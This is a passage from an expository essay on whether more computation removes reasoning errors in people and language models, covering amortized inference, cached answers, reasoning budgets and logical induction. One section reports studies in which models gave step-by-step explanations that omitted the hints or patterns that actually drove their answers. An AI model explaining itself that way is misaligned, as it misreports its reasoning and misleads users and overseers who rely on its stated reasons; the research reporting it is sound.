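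In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea answered that the result depends on using the median. Even in this quarter of participants, the average valuation of mirrors was off in the usual direction, and errors on mirrors still correlated with departures on lotteries. He added that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, whose error rates fell sharply as they answered them.

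An example shows why the average and the median differ. Suppose 80 people out of 100 value the 10 percent mirror correctly at $2.50, and the other 20 pick a number at random between $0 and $25. The median is $2.50, but the average is $4.50. For the 90 percent mirror, the average is $20.50 instead of $22.50. A careless minority is enough to produce the pattern in the averages, and people who are careless with mirrors are probably careless with lotteries too, which would explain the correlation. Oprea also points out that about 75 percent of the errors go in the direction of the usual pattern, but random answers would do so about 82 percent of the time across his main gain and loss questions, because there is more room on that side of the correct value.

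Larger experiments have since supported the critics. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports similar comparisons with more than 4,000 people. Some versions emphasized that the riskless options carried no risk, and others asked people what they thought each option paid. When people understood that an option was riskless, the patterns mostly disappeared from the riskless choices but remained strong in the risky ones. The switch from a sure €30 to a chance of €40 in the raffle example is one of these patterns. These results make it less likely that difficulty with the arithmetic causes the reversal, and so less likely that more computation would remove it. They aren't conclusive, because the comprehension checks missed a substantial share of the riskless choices that people could have improved.

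### Intelligence and fast correct answers

Experimenters can compare people whose abilities already differ, since they can't give someone a larger working memory. If limited capacity causes a bias, more able people should show less of it. The comparison is imperfect because more able people often also know better methods.

Some biases hardly vary with cognitive ability. In 2007, Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported on more than 1,400 students who judged factual claims related to their own lives, such as claims about smoking. Smokers and nonsmokers differed in what they believed, an example of myside bias, and students with higher ability showed about as much of it as the others. The higher-ability students may be better at finding arguments for their own side. Anchoring seems similar. *What have I just done?* cites a 2009 study in which people anchored regardless of how they scored on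 puzzles like the bat and ball. In Nairobi, a higher intelligence test score didn't make the large bonus any more effective.

Where ability does help, it doesn't always work through longer thinking. Wim De Neys and his colleagues have people answer a reasoning problem twice, first under a tight deadline and a mental load, and then with as much time as they like. Many who end with the correct answer had already given it the first time, so deliberation didn't produce it. An experimenter who only compared fast and slow responses at the end might credit the extra time with knowledge these people already had.

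### What would count against the theory

A bias that survives extra effort may still be resource-rational. The shopper who remembers both jars of coffee as "about €6" may be sensibly saving memory for other things. To test this explanation, the experimenter has to change the stage at which the detail is lost, by letting people look longer or look again. In Nairobi the exact percentages stayed on the screen, so forgetting them can't explain why the students ignored base rates. They may still have had trouble understanding what the percentages meant, which would fit the better results with counts.

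Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals but unlimited ability to optimize would choose differently. A choice made with a sensible shortcut can be improvable without being a mistake, given the time and effort that more thinking would take. The experiments mostly show whether more computation would remove an error, which is a separate question from whether the error is resource-rational.

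A model with a limit specified in advance is in doubt if an experimenter relaxes that limit, people use the extra resources, and the error stays the same. The Bayesian sampler, for example, would be wrong if people who drew ten times as many samples still hedged their probability estimates as much as before. The broader theory is harder to refute because a researcher can always propose another limit. It would be much less appealing if people kept spending effort where it doesn't help and withholding it where it would help a lot, even after extensive practice with feedback. The bus experiment suggests that they don't, at least for simple predictions.

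The bat-and-ball problem is the hardest case for the theory among these experiments. Checking the tempting answer takes a few seconds: if the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat costs 110, and together they cost 120 instead of 110. Each question had an even chance of being the one that paid $130, so a check that raised a student's chance of being right by only ten percentage points was worth $6.50, more than a day's income. But about half the answers were still wrong. A few seconds of time and energy can't plausibly be worth that much. The theory's defenders can argue that trusting an answer that comes easily is a good habit on average, and that people have no signal of when to check. They would then have to measure how often such answers are right in ordinary life, and explain why the prospect of a month's income isn't a strong enough signal.

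## How cached answers change the prediction

Trusting an answer that comes easily is a sensible habit if the person once worked out most such answers properly. When children are learning to add, they count upwards, so the time they need for 7 + 2 depends on the smaller number. By the age of 10 they can remember some of these sums, and the size of the numbers makes much less difference. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) describes this as learning how to think, because the child stores the result of a calculation.

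In the sampling models, extra time allows more samples or more steps of adjustment, which reduces the error. Someone who remembers an answer takes none of these steps, so if the answer is wrong, extra time helps only if they use it to work the problem out again.

### How amortized inference works

Remembering that 7 + 2 is 9 helps only when the same sum comes up again. Amortized inference also helps with new problems. A person or program first solves many problems of one kind slowly, learns a mapping from a problem's features to its answer, and then uses the mapping instead of the slow method. Dasgupta and Gershman (2021), in *Memory as a Computational Resource*, treat amortized inference as an extension of storing single results. The name comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes a large cost by spreading it over many years.

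Suppose a mechanic needs ten minutes to find out whether a warning light signals a real fault. After 50 cars, the mechanic has learned how often the light is right, and judges each later car in ten seconds. The first thousand cars take about 11 hours instead of 167.

The mechanic loses flexibility in exchange. Bayes' rule takes two inputs, the evidence and a description of how the world produces such evidence, but the learned mapping takes only the evidence. Say that half the cars at this garage have the fault, and that the light comes on in 90 percent of faulty cars and 10 percent of sound ones. When the light is on, the chance of a fault is then 90 percent. At another garage, where only 10 percent of cars have the fault, the chance is

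$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

A mechanic who moves there and keeps using the old mapping will still say 90 percent. A colleague who trained at garages where the lights were nearly useless and fault rates varied widely from one garage to another will have learned to go by the garage's fault rate, and will say 10 percent about the same car. The first mechanic ignores the base rate and the second ignores the evidence, although each rule was accurate where the mechanic learned it.

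Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues ran an experiment much like this in 2020, which *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* summarizes. People who practiced on problems with strong evidence and uninformative base rates learned to ignore base rates, and made mistakes on later problems where base rates mattered. People who practiced on the opposite kind of problem learned to neglect the evidence. The two groups answered the same test problems differently. The researchers attribute this to limited capacity, which forces a mapping to specialize in the cases it meets most often. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes a simulation in which a neural network with only one hidden unit (an element between input and output) ignored base rates in some conditions and responded too weakly to evidence in others.

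People also follow Bayes' rule less closely when the numbers are unfamiliar. Cohen and colleagues found in 2017 that people's judgments about medical tests were further from the correct answer when the problem used unbelievable figures, such as a test that wrongly flags 80 percent of healthy people. Someone who applied the rule would do equally well with any numbers.

### Answers that carry over

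Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, looked for reuse within one session. They told 146 people that an enemy was bribing the officers of an army. The general defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior does and 0.3 if not. One question was about a middle-ranking officer, given whether the officer's two subordinates had defected. A harder question was about the general, given the same information and whether the general's other direct subordinate had defected, so answering it can include answering the easier one.

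When the easier question came first, people's answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28. When the easier question came last, the correlation was −0.11, which is compatible with zero. In a second experiment, which measured response times, people answered the harder question faster relative to a comparable question if the easier one had come first.

If both subordinates defected, the chance that their superior defected is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84 percent. If the general's other direct subordinate defected too, the chance that the general defected is 80 percent. Someone who hurriedly answers 60 percent to the first question and reuses that figure will get 73 percent for the second, even if the rest of their calculation is correct.

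This person's two answers are wrong but coherent. Gershman and Goodman used the rules of probability to calculate each prediction from the person's answer to the easier question, so the distance between prediction and answer measures incoherence. That distance was smaller among people who could reuse their first answer. Caching apparently made people more self-consistent while preserving whatever mistake they had started with.

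Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017), in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, tested whether one such mistake carries over to a later question. Participants imagined a photograph that contained, for example, a table, and estimated the chance that it also contained an object beginning with C. Some were given a cannon, a cow and a canoe as examples, and they made lower estimates than the others, much as naming rare causes of death can lower estimates. Everyone then estimated the chance of an object beginning with C or R, this time without examples. The people who had seen examples earlier again gave lower estimates.

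A second experiment, with 80 people, tested what people carry over from the first question to the second. If they reuse their finished estimate for C, memorizing digits during the first question should make the second answer worse, because a distracted person starts with a more biased estimate. If they reuse the individual objects they imagined, distraction during the first question should reduce the effect, because they would have fewer biased examples to reuse. The effect was largest when people memorized digits during the first question, which suggests that they reused the estimate. The effect was not significant when the second question was about T or R, for which the earlier answer was useless. Some of these results only just reached significance, so the evidence that people reuse estimates instead of examples is modest. If people do reuse estimates, ten more seconds on the first question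 would improve both answers, while ten more seconds on the second would improve only the part about R.

Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2018 that answers can influence one another even when the problems are unrelated. This carry-over may help explain why answers in opinion surveys depend on the order of the questions.

### Habits and plans

Animals cache the values of actions too. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, modeled a standard experiment in which hungry rats learn to press a lever and then collect a food pellet. The experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the pellets with illness, and counts lever presses while no food arrives. Rats with moderate training press much less than before, but rats with extensive training keep pressing.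 The extensively trained rats have stored the value of pressing the lever but not which food gave it that value, so the stored value doesn't change when the pellets become unattractive.

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses either planning or cached values, whichever gives the less uncertain estimate. Planning can give good estimates from little experience, so the brain relies on it early in training, but each step of looking ahead adds some error. Cached values take longer to learn and involve no search, so the brain relies on them later, mainly for actions several steps away from the reward. In a task with two actions and two different foods, rats remain sensitive to the value of the food even after extensive training. In the model, this happens because their experience is divided between the two actions and foods, so the cached values stay uncertain for longer.

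More accurate planning would shift this balance, so a mind with more computation should act from habit less often. But in the model, uncertainty depends on training. Making the food unattractive doesn't make the cached value of the lever less certain, so a well-trained rat gets no signal that it should now plan.

People can also combine the two. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, describe simulating a few steps ahead and using habitual values for everything beyond that. People in the study looked fewer steps ahead under time pressure. A chess player does something similar by calculating three moves and judging the resulting position by feel. With more time, the player can calculate six moves and rely on feel only for what comes later. But if the player's feel for endgames is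 wrong, the error will keep affecting their choices until they can calculate all the way to the endgame.

### Quick answers in neural networks

A neural network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, so one pass takes about as much calculation for a hard question as for an easy one of the same length. This makes a network a natural way to store a quick mapping from questions to answers. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) had already described algorithms that do computation in advance so that they can answer many later questions quickly.

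We can measure what this costs in a variational autoencoder, a system that learns to describe data such as images by a few hidden causes. One part of it, the encoder, guesses the causes of each image in a single pass. The guess is usually worse than the best one the system could find by working on that image for longer. This shortfall is the amortization gap:

$$\text{amortization gap} = F(q_{\text{encoder}}) - F(q_{\text{best}})$$

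Here $F$ is a penalty for guesses that explain the image badly, $q_{\text{encoder}}$ is the encoder's guess, and $q_{\text{best}}$ is the best guess of the same mathematical form. Suppose the penalty is 90 for the encoder's guess, 84 for the best guess of that form, and 81 for the exact Bayesian answer. More computation on this image can lower the penalty from 90 to 84 but no further, because guesses of that form are too simple to match the exact answer.

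In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) tried to close the gap by training a network to revise its guess repeatedly. In a 2025 paper with the same main title, performance improved with the number of revision steps on a range of prediction and data-generation tasks.

Researchers have recently applied the idea to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer can learn from examples in its prompt without changing the values it learned in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains this as amortized inference: training uses a lot of compute to teach the network a rule for learning from examples, and each pass reuses that rule. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarizes work by Reuter and colleagues, who trained transformers on simulated data and compared their answers with those of slow,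 accurate sampling methods. The transformers' answers were often close, even on data that differed from their training data.

A cached answer need not be as rigid as the mechanic's. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) puts earlier data sets at the start of the prompt to show the network what to expect, like giving the mechanic the new garage's records. The base rate then becomes one of the inputs to the mapping. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) proves that a transformer's layers can carry out successive steps towards a Bayesian answer, with an error that depends on the number of layers. A single pass can therefore include real calculation, up to a limit. These results concern what transformers can do on well-defined statistical problems, and it is less clear how far they apply to a language model answering an everyday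 question.

DeepMind's 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much further computation can improve a quick answer. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search then tries out continuations, using the network's estimates for the positions where it stops. On the Elo rating scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven, the program scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so the network's next quick answer already included some of what the search had found.

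The search improves on the network's estimates because the rules of Go determine what each move leads to and who has won, regardless of those estimates. Opponents have still found positions that strong Go programs misjudge. Someone judging whether a project will finish on time has no such rules to correct a bad first guess.

### Better training or more thinking

Training compute can improve the quick answer itself, but only if the training includes cases that show its error. Ten times as many cars from the first garage would make the mechanic even more certain of 90 percent. Cars from garages with different fault rates would teach the mechanic to take the rate into account, provided the mapping has enough capacity. The mechanic could then give the corrected answer in the same amount of time.

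Test-time compute does not change the mapping, so its effect depends on how the system uses the extra compute. If the mechanic's quick estimates vary between 85 and 95 percent, averaging a hundred of them gives 90, which removes the scatter but leaves the 40-point error. If the system starts from the quick answer and adjusts it step by step, the error shrinks gradually, as in the anchoring model. *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* describes a theory of the brain in which reasoning starts from the belief reached by earlier reasoning under similar conditions. If the system instead ignores the quick answer and applies Bayes' rule, the error disappears in one step.

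A resource-rational thinker also has to decide when to work the answer out again. Suppose the mechanic expects from experience that the quick answer is off by about one point, but at the new garage it is off by 40. If a proper check takes effort equivalent to five points of error, the mechanic won't check. Cutting that effort to a quarter changes nothing, because 1.25 points is still more than the one-point error the mechanic expects to remove. Cutting it to a tenth makes the check worth doing, and the check then removes the whole 40-point error.

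Unlike the sampling models, this account predicts that an error in a cached answer can stay the same while thinking comes to take much less effort, and then vanish suddenly. This might be why many of the confident students in Nairobi still got the bat-and-ball problem wrong when the bonus was large. The explanation is hard to refute, though, because an error that persists with one bonus might disappear with a bigger one.

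### Reasoning that defends the first answer

Extra thinking can also go into justifying an answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models a set of example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and wrote step-by-step explanations that supported A without mentioning the pattern. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites a later experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which models that use reasoning tokens were given questions containing a hint. When the hint had influenced their answer, the models mentioned it less than half the time.

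An explanation that leaves out the hint doesn't prove that the model chose its answer before reasoning. The hint might have affected each step of the reasoning, in which case the reasoning did produce the answer. One test is to stop the model after its first few sentences and make it answer immediately. If it nearly always gives the answer it would have given at the end, the rest of the reasoning made little difference. This is harmless on easy questions, where the first answer is already right, but it matters on questions where the first answer is usually wrong.

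The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. In Kraishan's experiments on seven models, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias, but an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions. With so few questions, the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057), so this promising result needs a larger test.

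### A check for cached answers

The rat experiment suggests a general test: change the problem so that the cached answer becomes wrong, and see whether extra thinking corrects it.

The Monty Hall puzzle is a good candidate because its answer is famous. A contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three. Now suppose the host doesn't know where the prize is, opens one of the other two doors at random, and finds nothing behind it. The contestant's first choice is right with probability ⅓, and the host then always opens an empty door. The first choice is wrong with probability ⅔, and the host then opens an empty door half the time, which also gives ⅓. The two cases are equally likely, so switching wins half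 the time. Someone who still says two thirds is probably repeating the famous answer.

A wrong answer might also mean that the system can't do the calculation. The tester should therefore add an unfamiliar problem with the same mathematics, such as one about an inspector who opens sealed boxes at random to look for a faulty part.

| Altered puzzle, quick answer | Altered puzzle, long thinking | Unfamiliar problem, long thinking | Likely explanation |
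|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Extra thinking replaces the cached answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The system can do the calculation but keeps the cached answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The system lacks the method, so more of the same thinking is unlikely to help |
| Right | Right | Right | The quick mapping already covers the change |

The tester should also give the original puzzle. If a system given more time to think abandons the correct answer to the original as often as it abandons the cached answer to the altered version, it is only changing its answers more. The alteration also has to be new to the system. Textbooks already include versions of Monty Hall in which the host doesn't know where the car is, so a language model may have learned the answer to those as well, and a correct reply wouldn't show that it had worked the answer out.

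## What limits AI systems have in place of the brain's

A language model that gives the standard Monty Hall answer to an altered version of the puzzle may have lacked the computation to work out the new answer, or may have had enough and stopped too early. To tell which, we need to know what limits the model. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that three limits shape human thought. People have limited time, so they must learn everything they know from less than a million hours of experience. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. They also have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

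Griffiths uses these limits to explain human abilities as well as errors. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube need around 50 moves and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side. A computer can solve any position in at most 20 moves by looking up the shortest path in an enormous table, whereas the human method fits in a short booklet. Griffiths argues that a machine with enough computation wouldn't need intermediate goals, because it could plan all the way to the end.

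The first limit mostly doesn't apply to AI systems. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to someone talking without a break for 5,000 years. A million hours of nonstop talking would produce only 9 billion words. Alibaba later trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, 4,000 times the number of words in those million hours. But this experience is uneven, since the training data may include a famous puzzle thousands of times and not include a particular user's situation at all.

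Developers can relax the second limit by buying more hardware, but computation they use for one purpose is still unavailable for another. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each working on part of a job. Griffiths expects a mind with limited computation to break up jobs in this way.

The third limit only partly disappears. A developer can copy everything a model learned in training onto any number of machines. But running copies usually exchange text, much as people do, and copies in separate conversations often exchange nothing. Two copies can therefore give contradictory answers on the same day, whereas a person asked the same question twice would probably remember the first answer.

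### The budgets one by one

A model's parameters (the values set during training) limit how much it can store. GPT-OSS-20B has about 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion and uses 3 billion (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*). Lennie estimates that the brain, too, can keep only a small fraction of its neurons substantially active at once. The sizes are harder to compare, because the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons and nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one connection.

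By a common rule of thumb, a model does about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it generates, and training takes about six for each token of data. Training a model with 3 billion active parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Generating an answer with 8,000 reasoning tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹³, so training, which is amortized inference on a huge scale, uses as much computation as about 13 billion such answers. Researchers don't agree on how to count the brain's operations, so there is no fair comparison with humans.

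The work per token doesn't grow with a question's difficulty, so hard questions may need many tokens. Suppose a lamp depends on two of 16 switches, and someone has to find the pair from a record of which switches were on and whether the lamp was lit. There are 120 possible pairs. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave language models puzzles of this kind with 3 to 16 candidates. When DeepSeek's V3 model had to answer immediately, its accuracy soon fell to chance or below as the number of candidates grew. DeepSeek's R1 model, which reasons before answering, stayed almost perfect.

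Models also have a limited context, the text they can process at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model has a context of 1,050,000 tokens and can write at most 128,000 of them. People, by contrast, struggle to keep track of letters three places back in the N-back task. A model with price tags in its context doesn't have the shopper's problem of remembering both jars of coffee as "about €6". But a model can still fail to use text in its context as it should. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models of the time used facts at the beginning or end of a long prompt more reliably than facts in the middle. Newer models may not have this weakness, which a tester can check by moving a fact around the prompt.

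The remaining budgets are money and time. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic charges the same for Claude Fable 5.2. The smaller models that Guan and colleagues tested used an average of 8,281 reasoning tokens per question, which would cost 33 cents at this price. For someone who values their time at 50 cents a minute, that equals about 40 seconds.

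*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, writes 52.8 tokens per second. If we count a token as a word, that is about 20 times as fast as ordinary speech, but writing 8,281 tokens takes more than two and a half minutes. GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations of computer tasks.

Each limit could produce a different kind of inconsistency:

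| Limit | How it could cause inconsistency | What would relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The model never stored a fact or method, and guesses differently each time | A bigger model |
| Training data | A quick answer fits common cases but not unusual ones | Training on more varied cases |
| Work per token | The model answers before it could have finished the calculation | More reasoning tokens |
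| Context | Earlier statements are missing or have too little effect | A longer or better-used context, or a record that copies share |
| Price and delay | Reasoning stops while it would still help | A higher effort setting, or cheaper and faster hardware |

### The price developers put on thinking

Researchers have to infer from people's behavior how they weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits, but developers and users set much of this tradeoff for AI systems. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists five effort levels for its Claude models. The model skips reasoning on simple tasks at the lowest level and can reason at any length at the highest. Most models default to a level between these, so an inconsistency seen at the default level may disappear at a higher one.

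Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, measured Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, at different effort levels. From the lowest level to the highest, output grew elevenfold and the score on a general index of ability rose from 58 to 66. The last step raised the score from 65 to 66 and added $1.04 to the cost of each task. A user who values that point at less than $1.04 per task is better off stopping one level earlier and accepting the extra errors. The index measures ability, though, and consistency might rise faster or slower.

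Users can pay more for faster answers. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 is up to 2.5 times as fast and doubles the price. At that maximum speed, a 33-cent answer that normally takes two and a half minutes arrives a minute and a half sooner for another 33 cents, which is worthwhile for anyone whose time is worth more than 22 cents a minute. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service, and takes 40 percent off for eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours. Users can also save money by choosing a weaker model. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic recommends starting with Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

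Some developers also train a model to be brief. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) describes a training reward that combines correctness with brevity, with a weight γ that sets how much brevity counts. γ plays the same role as the weight on time in Lieder's formula for choosing between strategies.

A penalty on long reasoning can work well on average but lower accuracy on problems that need more reasoning. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) penalized a small model for reasoning beyond 2,048 tokens. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on problems where the model had used fewer than 512 tokens before the penalty, but fell by 5.9 points where it had used between 2,048 and 4,095. Errors like these come from a habit of stopping early, so raising the limit on reasoning tokens wouldn't necessarily remove them.

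### How well models ration their thinking

A resource-rational model would use more computation where it helps more. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tested 33 models on simple questions and on hard ones that require more reasoning, and none handled both optimally. Reasoning models often wrote hundreds of unnecessary tokens on the simplest questions, while large non-reasoning models often did worse on the hard questions than much smaller reasoning models. Attempts to fix one problem often made the other worse.

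Guan and colleagues measured the waste in more detail. They cut off the reasoning of six open-weight models on mathematics, science and programming questions at successive points, and had the model answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3 percent of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had first peaked, and final accuracy was 9 points below the peak. A rule that always stopped at the best point could have matched the accuracy of full reasoning with 14.2 percent of the tokens.

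No real system could follow this rule, because the best stopping point is known only afterwards. Picking the best of many noisy measurements also exaggerates the loss. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a question is 50 percent at each of ten stopping points. With 16 answers sampled at each point, the highest measured accuracy will average about 69 percent, so accuracy will seem to fall 19 points by the end although nothing has changed. The measured drop was largest, at 17 points, on multiple-choice science questions, where lucky guesses are most likely. The finding that much of the reasoning is unnecessary is more convincing than the finding that the extra reasoning does harm.

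The 14.2 percent figure is therefore not comparable with the 86 percent people achieved in the planning experiments, where the standard did not rely on hindsight.

Training can bring models closer to a good trade-off between accuracy and the length of their reasoning. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model to choose no, short or long reasoning at the start of each response. Its average response to a set of mathematics problems fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, while accuracy fell only from 79.6 to 78.2 percent. *When2Think* (2026) reports a saving of 27.9 percent on a 30-question mathematics competition, while accuracy rose from 46 to 56 percent, a gain of only three questions.

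Models may also adapt without any reward for saving computation. In the switch puzzles, Hu and colleagues found that models mostly checked one pair at a time when there were few switches, and moved towards eliminating many pairs at once when there were more. The models also used elimination less when exactly one of the two right switches had to be on to light the lamp than when both did. Elimination makes slower progress under the exactly-one rule. For example, if eight of the 16 switches are on and the lamp is lit, 64 of the 120 pairs remain possible under that rule, compared with 28 if both right switches must be on.

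Hu and colleagues' results support the claim that models change strategy in a sensible direction, which is weaker than their conclusion that resource rationality emerges when models reason at length. The researchers didn't compare the models with the best possible trade-off between accuracy and computation, and the models may have learned from human text which method suits which puzzle. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that at least one model wrote more reasoning on items that took people longer, even after the researchers accounted for the items' length, but this doesn't show that the benefit justified the extra computation.

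Models do much worse when several questions share one token budget. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions, a point value for each question, and a single limit on reasoning tokens for each exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran out of tokens. On 20-question exams, the five open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves did substantial work on only 40 percent of the questions.

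Point values had almost no effect on which questions the models worked on. On one set of 10-question exams, the questions they worked on overlapped by 59 percent with those worth the most points per token, exactly what chance would produce, and by 76 percent with the earliest questions. The models also spent about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed to solve even with a large separate budget. When told to plan, they spread their tokens more evenly but did not shift them towards the valuable questions.

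The order of the questions does not affect their value, so this is the same kind of incoherence that the wheel of fortune produced. When the easiest questions were worth the most, putting the hardest ones first lowered the scores of the two strongest models by 16 to 19 points. On 20-question exams with a shared token budget, all seven models scored lower, by an average of 5 points, than when each question had an equal share of the tokens. Part of that difference may arise because the equal-share test presents each question separately, which also removes distraction. A bigger shared budget would let the models reach more questions, but if it is still too small for the whole exam, they will probably neglect the same valuable questions at the end.

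Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, attribute such failures to models being unable to predict how much computation a task needs. They train models to make this prediction and to decide whether to attempt a problem.

### Problems that no hardware makes easy

Better rationing and faster chips don't remove the limits that come from mathematics. Suppose a host invites 50 people, each of whom will come with probability one half, independently of the others. The host has a list of conditions for a good evening, such as "Ana comes, or Ben stays away, or Carla comes". The probability that the evening meets every condition is the number of guest combinations that do so, divided by 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵). The host's beliefs about the guests are simple, but to be coherent, the host must assign exactly this probability to a good evening. Even knowing whether the probability is above zero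 requires knowing whether any combination meets every condition.

Computer scientists call problems like this NP-hard. In the worst cases, the work required by every known general method grows explosively with the size of the problem, and most researchers believe no method can avoid this. If the host tries every combination, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more guests. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks, which are diagrams of which facts directly influence which others, is also NP-hard.

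Sampling doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose only one combination meets the conditions. The host imagines a thousand random evenings, finds that none of them works, and puts the chance of a good evening at zero, which is almost exactly right. The host then hears that the evening did meet every condition, and wonders whether Ana came. None of the imagined evenings fits this news, so the host can only guess 50 percent. That guess can never be off by more than 50 points, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no efficient method can guarantee a smaller error on every question of this kind unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

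These theorems are about the hardest cases. If the guests sit at ten tables of five, and each condition concerns people at only one table, the host needs to check 32 combinations per table, or 320 overall. An extra table adds 32 combinations, while an extra seat at every table doubles the work. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued in 2008 that minds can handle NP-hard problems when the feature that makes the work grow so quickly, here the size of a table, stays small in the situations they face. So NP-hardness rules out a machine that is fast and exact on every problem, but it doesn't show that typical problems are hard.

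The difficulty of inference also can't explain most of the errors in the experiments on people. The breast cancer problem takes a few multiplications and a division, which any computer can do instantly. If a language model gets it wrong, we should look for a missing method or a cached answer before concluding that the inference was too hard.

### Knowing everything that follows

Coherence requires even more than solving NP-hard problems. If one statement implies another, a coherent person can't find the first more likely than the second. Anyone coherent who is certain of the rules of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem that follows from them. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein et al., 2016) points out that these theorems include the output of every computation that eventually finishes. So a coherent agent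 would already know the result of a program that takes a billion years to run.

We therefore need a standard for reasoners that haven't finished calculating. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed one based on trading. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. A reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share, and these prices change daily as the reasoner calculates. Very roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

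Suppose statement A implies statement B, but a reasoner prices a bet that pays a dollar if A is true at 60 cents, and the same bet on B at 50. A trader can sell the bet on A, buy the bet on B, and keep 10 cents. If A is true, so is B, and the two payouts cancel. If A is false, the trader owes nothing and may even collect a dollar. A trader who could repeat this forever would make unlimited profits. A logical inductor is defined to prevent this, so it can't keep making the same mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's beliefs become coherent in the limit and gave an algorithm for building one.

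A logical inductor also has sensible beliefs about a question before it knows the answer. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say that logical inductors outpace the process that supplies them with proofs. For example, they can learn to trust statements that fit a reliable pattern before anyone has proved them. If no efficient program can predict the remote digits of π, a logical inductor will learn to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 percent until it has calculated the answer. This partly answers Savage's question about betting on such a digit, but it doesn't settle when the digit is worth computing.

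The theorem's guarantee that a logical inductor will eventually remove its contradictions also has no deadline, so on any particular day the inductor can still assign A a higher probability than B. The algorithm is also much too slow for practical use. Language models lack even this guarantee, because nothing in their ordinary training ensures that they meet the standard. Their contradictions could therefore persist forever, even with more computation.

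## How to test an AI by varying its size and thinking time

Researchers can test whether more computation removes a language model's contradictions by putting the same questions to a bigger model, or to the same model with its reasoning switched on. One of these changes may affect an inconsistency when the other does not, so an experiment should measure the two effects separately.

Ajayi and colleagues did this with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They used 100 ladders, each made of seven increasingly attractive versions of a statement, and compared every version with 30 rival statements. Each pairing of a ladder with a rival gave one curve, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. The table shows the share of curves that never fell as the statement became more attractive.

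| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
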